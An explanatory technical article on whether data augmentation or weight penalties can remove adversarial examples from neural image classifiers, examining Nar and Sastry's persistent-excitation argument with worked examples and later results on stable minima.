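# Can data augmentation or penalties on the weights remove adversarial examples?

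## The question and the argument in outline

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. It is usually a photograph that looks the same as the original to a person but that the network assigns to a different class. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) described such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data, which suggested that the weakness was not an accident of one training run. The weakness remains after thousands of papers on it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled current commercial systems that interpret images, and they call the problem "still largely unsolved".

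Two simple ways to try to remove adversarial examples are to train the network on more data, including altered copies of existing data, and to add a penalty that keeps its weights small. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that extra data will not remove adversarial examples and that a suitable penalty on the weights may not exist. Their reasons depend on how training works, which is covered first.

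### Networks and training

A neural network of the basic kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The commonest such function, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A two-layer network is then

f(x) = W · max(0, Vx + b),

where x is the input (the pixel values of an image, say) and V, b and W are the parameters that training has to set. The numbers max(0, Vx + b) are the hidden-layer signals, the values that one layer passes to the next. W never acts on the image itself, only on those signals, and much of Nar and Sastry's case turns on this. With two classes the output can be a single score, whose sign gives the class.

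Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the labels of the training points, and a loss function measures how bad the fit is. Suppose the classes are horses and planes. Squared-error loss sets a target, say +1 for a horse and −1 for a plane, and squares the difference between score and target. Cross-entropy loss, for a horse with score s, is log(1 + e^(−s)). The two losses treat correctly classified points differently. A horse with a score of 3 has a squared-error loss of (3 − 1)² = 4, so training pulls the score back towards 1. Its cross-entropy loss is about 0.05, and a score of 6 would reduce that to about 0.0025. No finite score brings the cross-entropy loss to zero, so training can keep increasing the weights without limit.

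Gradient descent is the standard way of lowering the loss. The computer calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Under cross-entropy, a training point with a high score for its correct class barely affects this calculation, so it barely affects the weights.

The choice of loss alone can move the boundary between the classes. Nar and Sastry trained a small two-layer network on clusters of two-dimensional points, from six random initializations, and changed only the loss. Each time, cross-entropy put the boundary much closer to the data than squared error did. But with a four-layer network and photographs of horses and airplanes, neither loss kept the boundary far from unseen images.

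### Budget, margin and sensitivity

The perturbation budget defines "slightly" as the largest change an attacker may make, written as a radius ε in a stated norm. In the maximum norm, a budget of ε means that no single pixel value changes by more than ε. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. This is a maximum-norm budget of ε = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation that changes each number by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it states both the radius and the norm.

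A point's margin is its distance in input space to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. If the margin exceeds ε, the point has no adversarial example within the budget. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input.

A small example shows how margin and steepness bound the distance an attacker must move a point. The linear score f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 2 at the point (1, 1). It changes fastest along the direction (3, 4), by 5 per unit of Euclidean distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 5. An attacker must therefore move the point at least 2/5 = 0.4 to bring the score to zero, and here 0.4 is exactly enough because the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68). With the same score but a Lipschitz constant of 50, the guaranteed minimum distance would be only 0.04.

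The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule that no adversarial example lies closer than the score divided by the Lipschitz constant. For a curved function this is a lower bound, and the margin can be larger if the function is steep far away but nearly flat around the point. Large weights alone do not make a classifier fragile, because the bound depends on the ratio of the score to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying 3, 4 and 5 in the example by ten raises the score to 20 and the Lipschitz constant to 50, so the margin is still 0.4.

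A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation can change its output, but it is useless as a classifier. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a function that labels every image "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10 per cent, while a standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a robust accuracy of 0, despite 94.78 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. The question is therefore whether data augmentation or penalties on the weights can make a network robust at a useful level of accuracy.

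Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that is constant near each training point and still gives different answers at different training points, which a purely linear model cannot do. They add that a training algorithm will not necessarily find such a function.

### Four remedies that are easy to confuse

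Random data augmentation adds altered copies of training points, such as images that have been shifted, cropped, mirrored or given random noise. These alterations are chosen without regard to the network's weaknesses. Adversarial training also uses altered copies, but at each step it searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) expressed this as a min–max problem, in which training minimises the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

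Training on random noise can protect a network far less than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, with a budget ε of 0.25 in the maximum norm, and it misclassified 89.4 per cent of the adversarial examples. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel during training left the error rate at 86.2 per cent, and noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε left it at 90.4 per cent. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that noise fails because a random perturbation has zero average effect on a linear score, whereas an attacker picks the direction that changes the score most. The comparison with noise is still useful, but the 17.9 per cent figure overstates the strength of the defence, because the paper's attack took a single step and stronger attacks have since become standard.

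A regulariser is an extra term or constraint that steers training towards certain solutions. A data-independent regulariser depends only on the weights. The best-known example is weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. A data-dependent regulariser also depends on the training points. For example, it might penalise the steepness of the score around each point.

The same quantity can play either part. For a linear score w·x + b and a label y of +1 or −1, the worst perturbation of size ε in the maximum norm lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training with cross-entropy then amounts to minimising

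log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

over the training points. Here the size of the weights stands inside the loss, next to the data, and its influence fades once a point lies well clear of the boundary, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe. A data-independent penalty would add λ‖w‖₁ outside the logarithm, where it keeps the same force however comfortable the margins have become.

Nar and Sastry's two conclusions concern data augmentation and data-independent regularisers. They object to adversarial training separately, on other grounds. Their own proposed remedy, perturbing the hidden layers during training, uses the data.

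### The argument in five premises

Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley developed the argument. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (January 2019), Nar, Ocal and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to cross-entropy loss combined with signals that occupy only a few dimensions of the space available to them. They recommended a different loss. By November, Nar and Sastry had extended the explanation to squared error and expressed it in terms of persistent excitation, a concept from control engineering. Persistent excitation requires the signals reaching the parameters to keep varying in every direction long enough to determine the parameters' values.

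1. Robustness needs bounded sensitivity. If the score can change steeply around a training point, a small perturbation may carry that point across the boundary.

2. Gradient descent guarantees bounded sensitivity only if the signals reaching each layer are rich, which roughly means that they vary in enough independent directions. Where the signals never vary in some direction, the training loss gives no information about how the weights should treat that direction. Nar and Sastry prove guarantees of this kind for two-layer networks, with a different richness condition for each loss.

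3. Training makes the hidden-layer signals low-dimensional. The proof covers networks without the nonlinear step, and for ordinary networks the support is experimental.

4. More inputs therefore do not restore richness. The weights of a later layer act only on what the earlier layers pass on. If those layers send every image to some point on a single line, a million further images yield a million further points on the same line.

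5. A penalty on the weights is equivalent to enlarging the data only in special models. In linear regression with squared error, the penalty λ‖w‖² equals the cost of a set of invented measurements, one along each input direction and each with a target of zero, so the penalty supplies the directions that the real data lack. With cross-entropy the equivalence fails even for a linear model.

The second premise needs care because a richness condition in these theorems is sufficient for robustness, as Nar and Sastry describe it. When the condition fails, the theorems no longer guarantee robustness, but the network may still be robust for a reason they do not cover. The fourth premise relies on more than the third one proves. In a network without nonlinear steps, the hidden signals collapse to few dimensions whichever training points an engineer supplies, so extra points do not prevent the collapse.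 In ordinary networks, a different training set might leave the hidden signals in more dimensions, and only experiments can settle how often that happens.

### How strong the two conclusions are

The November paper's claim about data augmentation varies in strength. In the abstract, Nar and Sastry say that their results shed light on why "merely augmenting training data sets will not be an effective approach". When they draw the conclusion from their theorems, they are more cautious, writing that the results suggest added points will fail to provide persistent excitation, which is a narrower matter than robustness. They go furthest when they compare their work with a 2018 analysis by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, calling it "not possible" to achieve robustness simply by getting more training data. Schmidt and colleagues had studied single-layer linear classifiers on data that vary in every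 direction and concluded that more data would be enough. Nar and Sastry trace the disagreement to the low-dimensional signals that this simpler setting leaves out. Their explanation is plausible, but their theorems support only the cautious wording, because they do not prove that every network trained on every enlarged data set stays vulnerable.

They claim less about penalties. They say that a data-independent regulariser for neural networks "may not exist", but they don't prove that one is impossible. For cross-entropy, they report "no clear relationship" between penalising the size of the weights and enriching the training data. They also analyse a linear classifier whose classes stay separable after each training point has grown into a small ball. The loss then approaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit, so any bound on the weights excludes the best solution. This is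 a good reason to distrust the raw size of the weights as a measure of robustness, and it fits the earlier example in which multiplying every number by ten left the margin unchanged. Nar and colleagues had already called the effectiveness of the well-known regularisers "dubious" for neural networks, based on other researchers' experiments.

Neither paper considers every possible penalty on the weights. A proof that no such penalty works would have to specify a perturbation budget and a minimum accuracy. Without the accuracy requirement, the claim is false, because a penalty heavy enough to drive every weight to zero produces a constant function, whose output no perturbation can change.

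## Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation, the condition at the centre of Nar and Sastry's argument, comes from adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that estimate a machine's unknown constants while running it. An autopilot, for example, may have to learn from the aircraft's movements how strongly it responds to the rudder. If the aircraft only flies straight and level, the rudder hardly moves and the measurements contain almost no information about that response. Engineers first used the condition to decide whether they could identify parameters at all, as Mareels and Gevers (1988) recount, and later to guarantee that adaptive controllers converge exponentially fast. Sastry himself studied it in the 1980s.

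### The definition, and why the error shrinks

Let Φ(t) be the signal that reaches the parameters at time t. It is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers μ₁, μ₂ and T such that, for every starting time t,

μ₁I ≤ ∫ Φ(s)Φ(s)ᵀ ds ≤ μ₂I, with the integral running from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix inequality is a statement about directions. For any direction v of length 1, the squared component of the signal along v, added up over the window, must lie between μ₁ and μ₂. At a single moment a vector signal points only one way, but over each window it has to cover every direction. Because μ₁ is the same for every window, the signal also cannot fade.

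The rotating signal (cos t, sin t) meets the condition because the integral of its outer product with itself over one full turn is π times the identity. The constant signal (1, 1) fails because it has no component along (1, −1). The signal e^(−t)(cos t, sin t) turns through every direction but still fails, because the same integral over a window of fixed length shrinks toward zero as the window moves later in time.

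To see what the condition achieves, suppose that a measured output equals u(t)ᵀθ, where u is known and θ is not. Gradient descent in continuous time then changes the parameter error φ, the estimate minus the true value, according to

dφ/dt = −u(t)u(t)ᵀφ.

The squared length of φ falls at the rate 2(uᵀφ)². It never rises, and it falls only while the signal has a component along the error. Persistent excitation guarantees such a component within every window. The error might seem able to escape by turning away from the signal, but in this equation it can only move when uᵀφ is not zero, and then it shrinks. So each window removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, which is what exponential decay means. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, give the fraction explicitly. Over one window the squared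 error is multiplied by at most

1 − 2μ₁² / (u_max² T (1 + u_max² T)²),

where u_max is the greatest length of the signal. This is a pessimistic bound. For the rotating signal it guarantees a loss of only 6 per cent of the squared error per turn, whereas solving the equation exactly shows the error itself falling roughly as e^(−t/2), to a few per cent of its starting size in one turn.

According to Boyd and Sastry's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (1986), exponential convergence also requires persistent excitation. They studied a controller that makes a machine imitate a reference model. If the command signal contains only k frequencies and there are N unknown parameters, with k smaller than N, the estimates approach a set of dimension N − k but may never settle within it. The machine's output still comes to match the model's. *Neural Network-based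 Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes the same danger for neural network controllers, whose weights can drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded.

### When the data fade

Nar and Sastry illustrate the danger with a linear regression in which every measurement shrinks at each iteration. In a one-parameter version, suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is 0 and the step size is 0.5. The only measurement starts at x = 1 with target y = 10, and both halve after every step. Each update subtracts 0.5·x(xθ − y) from the estimate θ, so step t, counting from zero, multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5(0.25)^t.

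| Steps taken | Size of x | Error in the estimate | Training residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.38 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.24 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4.19 | 0.004 |

The product 0.5 × 0.875 × 0.969 × … converges to about 0.42. So about 42 per cent of the original error never goes away, even though the training residual goes to zero, and an engineer who watched only the residual would think the estimate was right. If the magnitude of the data had stayed constant, the error would have halved at each step and fallen below 0.01 after ten steps.

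The estimate stalls because the squares of the measurements, 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, add up to only 4/3. If x shrank more slowly, as 1/√(t + 1), the sum would grow without limit and the error would shrink to zero, though not exponentially. That signal isn't persistently exciting either. So an estimate can still converge to the correct value without persistent excitation, but fast convergence is no longer guaranteed.

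The ratio y/x equals 10 at every step, so the information never disappears. Gradient descent misses it only because its steps shrink as the data shrink. Control engineers have designed estimators that avoid this problem, including the one in *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026). In *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025), Hart, Patil and colleagues store and reuse past measurements, so their method for neural networks needs sufficient excitation only over a finite period.

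Nar and Sastry give other versions of the problem. Suppose a system's state is multiplied by an unknown number between 0 and 1 at each step, and an estimator runs a copy of the system with a guessed number. Without enough input, both states decay to zero, so they agree even if the guess is wrong. In a two-armed bandit problem, a gambler must find out which of two machines pays better. If the gambler stops trying the machine with the lower average payout too soon, they may never discover that it is the better one.

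### From one parameter to a layer

Ordinary network training uses the same images repeatedly at full strength, so the input signal does not fade. Nar and Sastry locate the problem deeper in the network, where each layer's output excites the next layer.

Each training image i sends a hidden-layer signal hᵢ into a weight matrix W. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a sum of terms gᵢhᵢᵀ, where gᵢ measures how the loss responds to that layer's output. If a direction v is perpendicular to every hᵢ throughout training, the gradient multiplied by v is zero, so training without a weight penalty leaves Wv at its random initial value. Adding an image to the training set changes Wv only if the image's hidden signal has a component along v.

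But an undetermined weight does not always lead to an adversarial example. If the earlier layers map every possible input to the same line, including perturbed images, an attacker cannot produce a component along v, and the arbitrary value of Wv never affects the output. The weight can cause an adversarial example only if the earlier layers give the training images no component along v but a small perturbation can add one.

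The standard theorem also assumes that the signal comes from outside, whereas hidden-layer signals depend on the weights being trained. Jenkins and colleagues analyse the equation with u replaced by u(t, φ), a signal that depends on the current error, so the strength of the excitation can depend on where the estimate starts. They still prove that the error vanishes if the signals are exciting enough from every bounded set of starting points, but it may not do so at a single exponential rate for all starting points. They warn that control researchers often wrongly infer such a rate from a rich external input. It would be a similar mistake to infer that hidden signals are rich because the set of images is rich, which supports Nar and Sastry's caution about adding data.

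*Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions* (2022) gives geometric conditions under which the signals from a single hidden layer are persistently exciting. Deeper networks have been analysed differently. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) studies why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks, and attributes this to sets of weight settings that gradient descent cannot leave once it enters them. A simple case is a pair of hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights. Both units receive the same gradients on any data, so they stay identical and the layer has one fewer independent signal. Joudaki and colleagues argue that the low-rank compression that helps a network generalise on a fixed task also moves it towards such sets. This is one way that new data can fail to restore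 a lost direction, though the paper studies learning ability rather than adversarial examples.

### What "true parameters" can mean

Nar and Sastry describe training as estimating a true mapping with ideal parameters. This is natural for an aircraft, because its response to the rudder is a physical quantity that helped produce the measurements. It is less clear what an image classifier's weights could estimate, because no neural network produced the labels "horse" and "plane".

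Even when a network produced the data, it may be impossible to recover its weights. Hart and colleagues give the example of a network with one weight in each of two layers, whose output is w₁w₀x. The settings w₁ = 2, w₀ = 3 and w₁ = 6, w₀ = 1 both multiply the input by 6, as do infinitely many others. In both settings, each layer is excited whenever x is not zero, because the first receives x and the second receives w₀x. But no amount of data can distinguish these settings, so exciting each layer separately is not enough to determine the network's weights. The weights of a ReLU network are not unique either, since multiplying the weights and offset into a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

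A large network with ten million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 images, has 500,000 training outputs. At any given setting of the weights, these outputs can respond to at most 500,000 independent directions of change in the weights. To a first approximation, at least 9.5 million independent directions therefore leave every training output unchanged. Once training has settled near a solution, persistent excitation of all the weights together is impossible.

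Hart and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by defining the ideal parameters as those that minimise the squared error over a whole region of possible inputs, plus a penalty σ‖θ‖² on the weights, within a bounded set that the engineer chooses. A large enough σ makes the minimiser unique, but then the "ideal" weights depend partly on the engineer's choice of σ. Their simulations support the practical worry behind the analogy, that a controller can track well with a poor model of what it has not yet encountered. Compared with a baseline, storing past data improved the network's approximation by about 59 and 75 per cent at points off the system's past path. In their main comparisons, the approximation improved while the tracking error stayed similar.

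One could replace the idea of true parameters with that of a true function, which many weight settings may represent. If that function is a person's classification of images, it is stable under changes too small for the person to notice, and a network that matched it everywhere would be robust. But training data that contain no perturbed images do not ensure that the network matches the person on such images.

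A network that learns the right function is still not robust if that function is steep. Nar and Sastry's discussion of linear regression shows this. When the inputs span every direction, gradient descent with a small enough step size finds the unique best-fitting matrix, but the Lipschitz constant of that matrix can be arbitrarily large. This problem doesn't affect their theorems for two-layer networks, which bound the sensitivity of whatever solution training reaches, whether or not it is the true one.

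### A condition on the learning rate

Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation*, put true parameters at the centre of their approach. They conjecture that a network's true parameters are also its most robust ones, and look for conditions under which gradient descent converges to them. Their theorem has two:

- The learning rate, which is the step size of gradient descent, stays below 1/L at every step, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. This L measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. It is a different quantity from the network's own Lipschitz constant, which concerns changes in the input.
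- Each step makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the direction that then remains to the true parameters θ*. In symbols, (θₖ − θₖ₊₁)ᵀ(θₖ₊₁ − θ*) ≥ 0.

The proof starts from a family of persistently excited systems, dΓ/dt = −ΦΦᵀ(Γ − θ*), all of which converge to θ*. It then shows that, for each step of gradient descent, some Φ would carry the system from θₖ to θₖ₊₁. This Φ is constructed afterwards to fit the step, and isn't the signal that reaches any layer. The conditions involve no measure of how rich the data are, so a network trained on a single photograph could satisfy them. The proof therefore doesn't answer Nar and Sastry's question about hidden-layer signals.

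The proof also does not distinguish the true parameters from other points where training might stop. It uses only two facts about θ*, that the loss gradient is zero there and that the angle condition holds. For example, a single weight θ with loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has equally good minima at −1 and +1. Between them L is 2, so a learning rate of 0.4 is allowed. Starting from −0.5, gradient descent moves to −0.65, then to about −0.80, and continues towards −1. The angle condition holds if θ* is −1 and fails if it is +1. If +1 were the robust solution, the theorem would not ensure that training reached it. In their experiments, Sridhar and colleagues found that the angle condition held throughout training with large batches, but they set θ* equal to the final weights, so they tested only whether training was moving towards the weights where it ended.

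A variant of the fading-data example reveals a further problem. Suppose the data stay at full strength, the loss is ½(θ − θ*)², for which L is 1, and the learning rate starts at 0.5 and is divided by four after each step. Every rate is below 1/L and every step points at θ*, so both conditions hold. Yet the error shrinks by exactly the factors behind the table above, and 42 per cent of it remains. The proof gives a positive lower bound on the excitation for each step separately, but the definition requires one bound for all steps. The theorem would need at least a positive lower bound on the learning rates. Real training runs are finite and seldom cut the rate this fast, so the flaw affects the theorem much more than the experiments.

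Sridhar and colleagues trained a baseline network, estimated L from that run, and trained again with a starting rate of 1/L or 2/L. For ordinarily trained networks, they report gains in accuracy under attack of up to 15 percentage points with a budget of 1/255 in the maximum norm. The attack was 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back inside the budget. For adversarially trained networks, they report gains of up to 0.7 points at 8/255 on AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Averaged over five random seeds, the largest gains were about 11 and 0.44 points. The 11-point gain raised a ResNet50's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24.8 to 35.8 per cent, so it still failed on almost two-thirds of the test images at an eighth of the usual budget.

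Routine tuning could produce a gain of 0.44 points. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 0.88 points from raising the batch size (the number of images per update) from 128 to 512 while also doubling the learning rate.

The pattern of gains does not fit the theorem well either. The theorem sets an upper limit on the learning rate, but the baseline rate of 0.1 was already below the estimated 1/L in three of the seven comparisons with ordinary training. Raising it to 1/L improved accuracy under attack in all three. Starting at 2/L, above the proven limit, gave the best result in five of the seven. Sridhar and colleagues say their limit is conservative and conjecture that rates just below 2/L also ensure persistent excitation. I would not rule that out from these results, but a simpler explanation is that large learning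 rates improve robustness for some other reason.

Later studies of the learning rate suggest that the two sets of gains Sridhar and colleagues measured may have different causes. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) found that, in adversarial training of a wide residual network, the loss on attacked test images rose after the learning rate dropped, while the curvature of the training loss grew. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that large steps can have substantially different effects in adversarial and standard training. In adversarial training, they tended to reduce the sharpness of the loss, though the paper leaves the general mechanism as an open question.

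## What is proved for two-layer networks

The step size also matters in Nar and Sastry's own theorems, along with a measure of how rich the training data are. Theorem 1 covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, Theorem 2 covers linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and Theorem 3 covers two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy. All three rest on the idea that gradient descent can end up only at certain solutions.

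### Squared error and the step size

For a loss ½cθ² with a single weight θ, the gradient is cθ, so a gradient descent step of size δ multiplies θ by 1 − δc. If the curvature c exceeds 2/δ, this factor is below −1, and each step moves θ further from the minimum. The same limit applies with many weights, so from a random start, gradient descent with a fixed step size can converge only where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/δ in every direction.

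Theorem 1 turns this limit on the loss into a limit on the slope of the network. Suppose for simplicity that the network has one output and no offsets, so its score for an input x is the sum of w_k · max(0, v_k·x) over the hidden units k. Unit k is active at the points x where v_k·x is positive. The derivation has three steps.

1. Change only w_k. The loss has curvature Σ(v_k·xᵢ)² in that direction, summed over the training points that activate the unit. This sum cannot exceed 2/δ.
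2. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σxᵢxᵢᵀ over the same points. It is the least that their squared components along any direction of length 1 can add up to. The sum in the first step is therefore at least λ‖v_k‖², which gives ‖v_k‖² ≤ 2/(δλ).
3. Change only v_k, in some direction u of length 1. The curvature is w_k²Σ(u·xᵢ)², which is at least w_k²λ. So w_k² is also at most 2/(δλ).

Unit k contributes at most |w_k|‖v_k‖ to the slope, which is at most 2/(δλ). If no input activates more than n units, and λ is now the smallest of these eigenvalues over all units, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most

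2n / (δλ).

With n = 10, δ = 0.01 and λ = 100, the bound is 20. If λ falls to 0.01, the bound rises to 200,000. For a network that fits the targets 0 and 1 exactly, Nar and Sastry's corollary guarantees a margin of 1 divided by twice the bound, which is 0.025 in the first case and 0.0000025 in the second. Both are far smaller than the Euclidean length of 1.74 that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. The true margin may be much larger, because the bound adds up the slopes of the active units as if they all pointed the same way.

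The bound does not depend on the target values, so it holds however steep the function behind the data is. A network with one hidden unit and one training point, x = 1 with target y, shows how this is possible. At an exact fit, the weights w and v satisfy wv = y, and the largest curvature of the loss is w² + v², which is at least 2y. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 can settle only where the curvature is at most 200, so it cannot settle on an exact fit if y is more than 100. In linear regression the curvature depends only on the inputs, so the step size does not limit the targets that can be fit.

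This kind of smoothness can therefore reduce accuracy. Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove that training with a non-vanishing step size cannot settle on a one-hidden-layer network that approximates a certain function well. The same training can settle on a network with two hidden layers that represents this function, so a limit proved for one hidden layer does not necessarily hold for deeper networks.

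### Why the shape of the data matters

λ is positive only if the points that activate each unit span the whole input space. For CIFAR-10, every hidden unit would have to be active on at least 3,072 training images, because each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

More data of the same kind does not improve the guarantee. Copying every training point once doubles all the sums over the data, so λ doubles, and the bound would halve if δ stayed the same. But the curvature of the loss also doubles at every setting of the weights, which halves the largest step size that lets training settle at a given solution. The product δλ therefore does not change. Copying the data has the same effect as doubling the step size, and it has no effect if the loss is an average over the points instead of a sum.

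The remaining factor is the shape of the cloud of points. Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σxᵢxᵢᵀ for the points that activate unit k. Applying the third step of the derivation to the direction of greatest variation gives δ ≤ 2/(w_k²Λ), so the bound 2n/(δλ) is at least n·w_k²·Λ/λ. If Λ is a thousand times λ, the best possible guarantee is a thousand times weaker than for data that vary equally in all directions, however many points there are. New points can help if they add variation in the directions where the data vary little, as random noise does.

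Offsets weaken the guarantee further. The full bound contains an extra term that grows with the size of the offsets and with μ, the length of the sum of the points that activate one unit. In the example with λ = 100, a largest offset of 1 and a μ of 500 would raise the bound from 20 to about 161. The guarantee is therefore weaker for data far from the origin than for data spread around it.

λ depends on both the training data and the trained network, although Nar and Sastry describe the requirement as a richness condition on the data. Its value depends on which points activate each unit after training, so an engineer cannot check the condition in advance. Two training runs on the same images can give different values.

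### Later work on stable minima

A stable minimum is one where gradient descent with a given step size can settle, and its sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss there. Several groups have asked what stability implies about the function the network computes.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a bound that does not require the data to span the input space. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, so a small change in x has the same effect on the score as some small change in W₁. If the score f hardly responds to the first-layer weights, it cannot respond much to the input either:

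‖slope of f in x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖slope of f in W₁‖.

At a flat minimum that fits the training points exactly, the slopes in the weights and in the input are both small on average over those points. The argument works for any depth and covers every input direction, including those in which the training data never vary. If all the training points lie on one line in a plane, λ is zero and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee, but Ma and Ying's inequality still limits the slope in the input at each training point.

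Their bound holds only at the training points and, with a further smoothness assumption, close to them, whereas Theorem 1 covers the whole input space. The bound also contains ‖W₁‖, and rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make this norm arbitrarily large. Ma and Ying argue that training does not do this in practice. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the norm rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 iterations and had reached only 2.27 by 50,000.

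Ma and Ying's theorem on adversarial robustness is too loose to certify a real network. In its simplest version, the bound on the slope near a training point contains the factor 2√(Np/δ), where N is the number of training points, p the number of weights and δ the step size. With 50,000 images, a million weights and a step size of 0.1, this factor alone is about 1.4 million. It is smaller in versions that assume a stricter kind of stability. The experiments better support the general tendency. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, larger learning rates and smaller batches led to smaller average slopes at the training points, but Ma and Ying did not measure accuracy under attack.

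Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show where the smoothing effect breaks down. They write a two-layer network as a sum of units a_k · max(0, u_k·x − t_k), plus a linear part, with each u_k of length 1, so that |a_k| is the slope that unit k adds when active. For data in a ball of radius R, they prove that at a stable minimum

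Σ |a_k| g(u_k, t_k) ≤ 1/δ − ½ + (R + 1)√(2 × loss).

The weighting g depends on the training data and is very small for a unit that few points activate, so such a unit can be steep while using little of the allowance. For points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a unit that switches on at distance |t| from the centre has a weighting roughly proportional to (1 − |t|)^(d+2). In ten dimensions, the weighting of a unit that switches on halfway between the centre and the edge is 0.5¹², or 1/4,096, times that of a unit that switches on at the centre, so it can be about 4,000 times steeper while using the same amount of the allowance.

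Nar and Sastry remark that convergence with a larger step size implies a smaller Lipschitz constant. This follows from their bound only if λ stays the same, but a network can also satisfy the stability limit with large weights on units that few points activate, which makes λ smaller.

Liang and colleagues observed this in a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten variables. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most 10 per cent of the points and kept large weights. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise, and they interpret this error as overfitting. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and the error was about 0.055. The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

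In the worst case, the gap between training and test error at stable minima shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)), ignoring constants, where N is the number of training points and d is the input dimension. At that rate, halving the gap in 100 dimensions would take about 10¹⁵ times as many points. For networks that minimise the loss with weight decay, the known rate is about N^(−1/4), so halving the gap would take about 16 times as many. These results concern ordinary test error and assume that points are spread evenly through a ball, which is not true of photographs. They are only indirectly relevant to adversarial examples. Stability constrains a network least where training data are scarce, and an attacker can move an input there.

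The flattest minimum is not always the best one either. Galli, Fox and colleagues (*Flatland*, 2026) designed training methods that keep the product of step size and sharpness above 2 throughout training and can reduce the sharpness to its lowest possible value. They found that reaching very flat regions too early may slow training and harm generalisation.

### Cross-entropy and the support vectors

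The stability argument gives no useful bound for cross-entropy when the network can classify every training point correctly, because the curvature of the loss shrinks as the weights grow. Nar and Sastry therefore study the direction in which the weights grow, which determines the position of the decision boundary.

Only the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors, influence that direction in the long run. A correctly classified point with score s contributes to the gradient with a factor of 1/(1 + e^s). For two points with scores of 2 and 4, the factors are 0.119 and 0.018, so the nearer point counts about 6.6 times as much. When all the weights of a linear classifier grow fivefold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the nearer point counts about 22,000 times as much. In Nar and Sastry's terms, the excitation from the more distant points does not persist.

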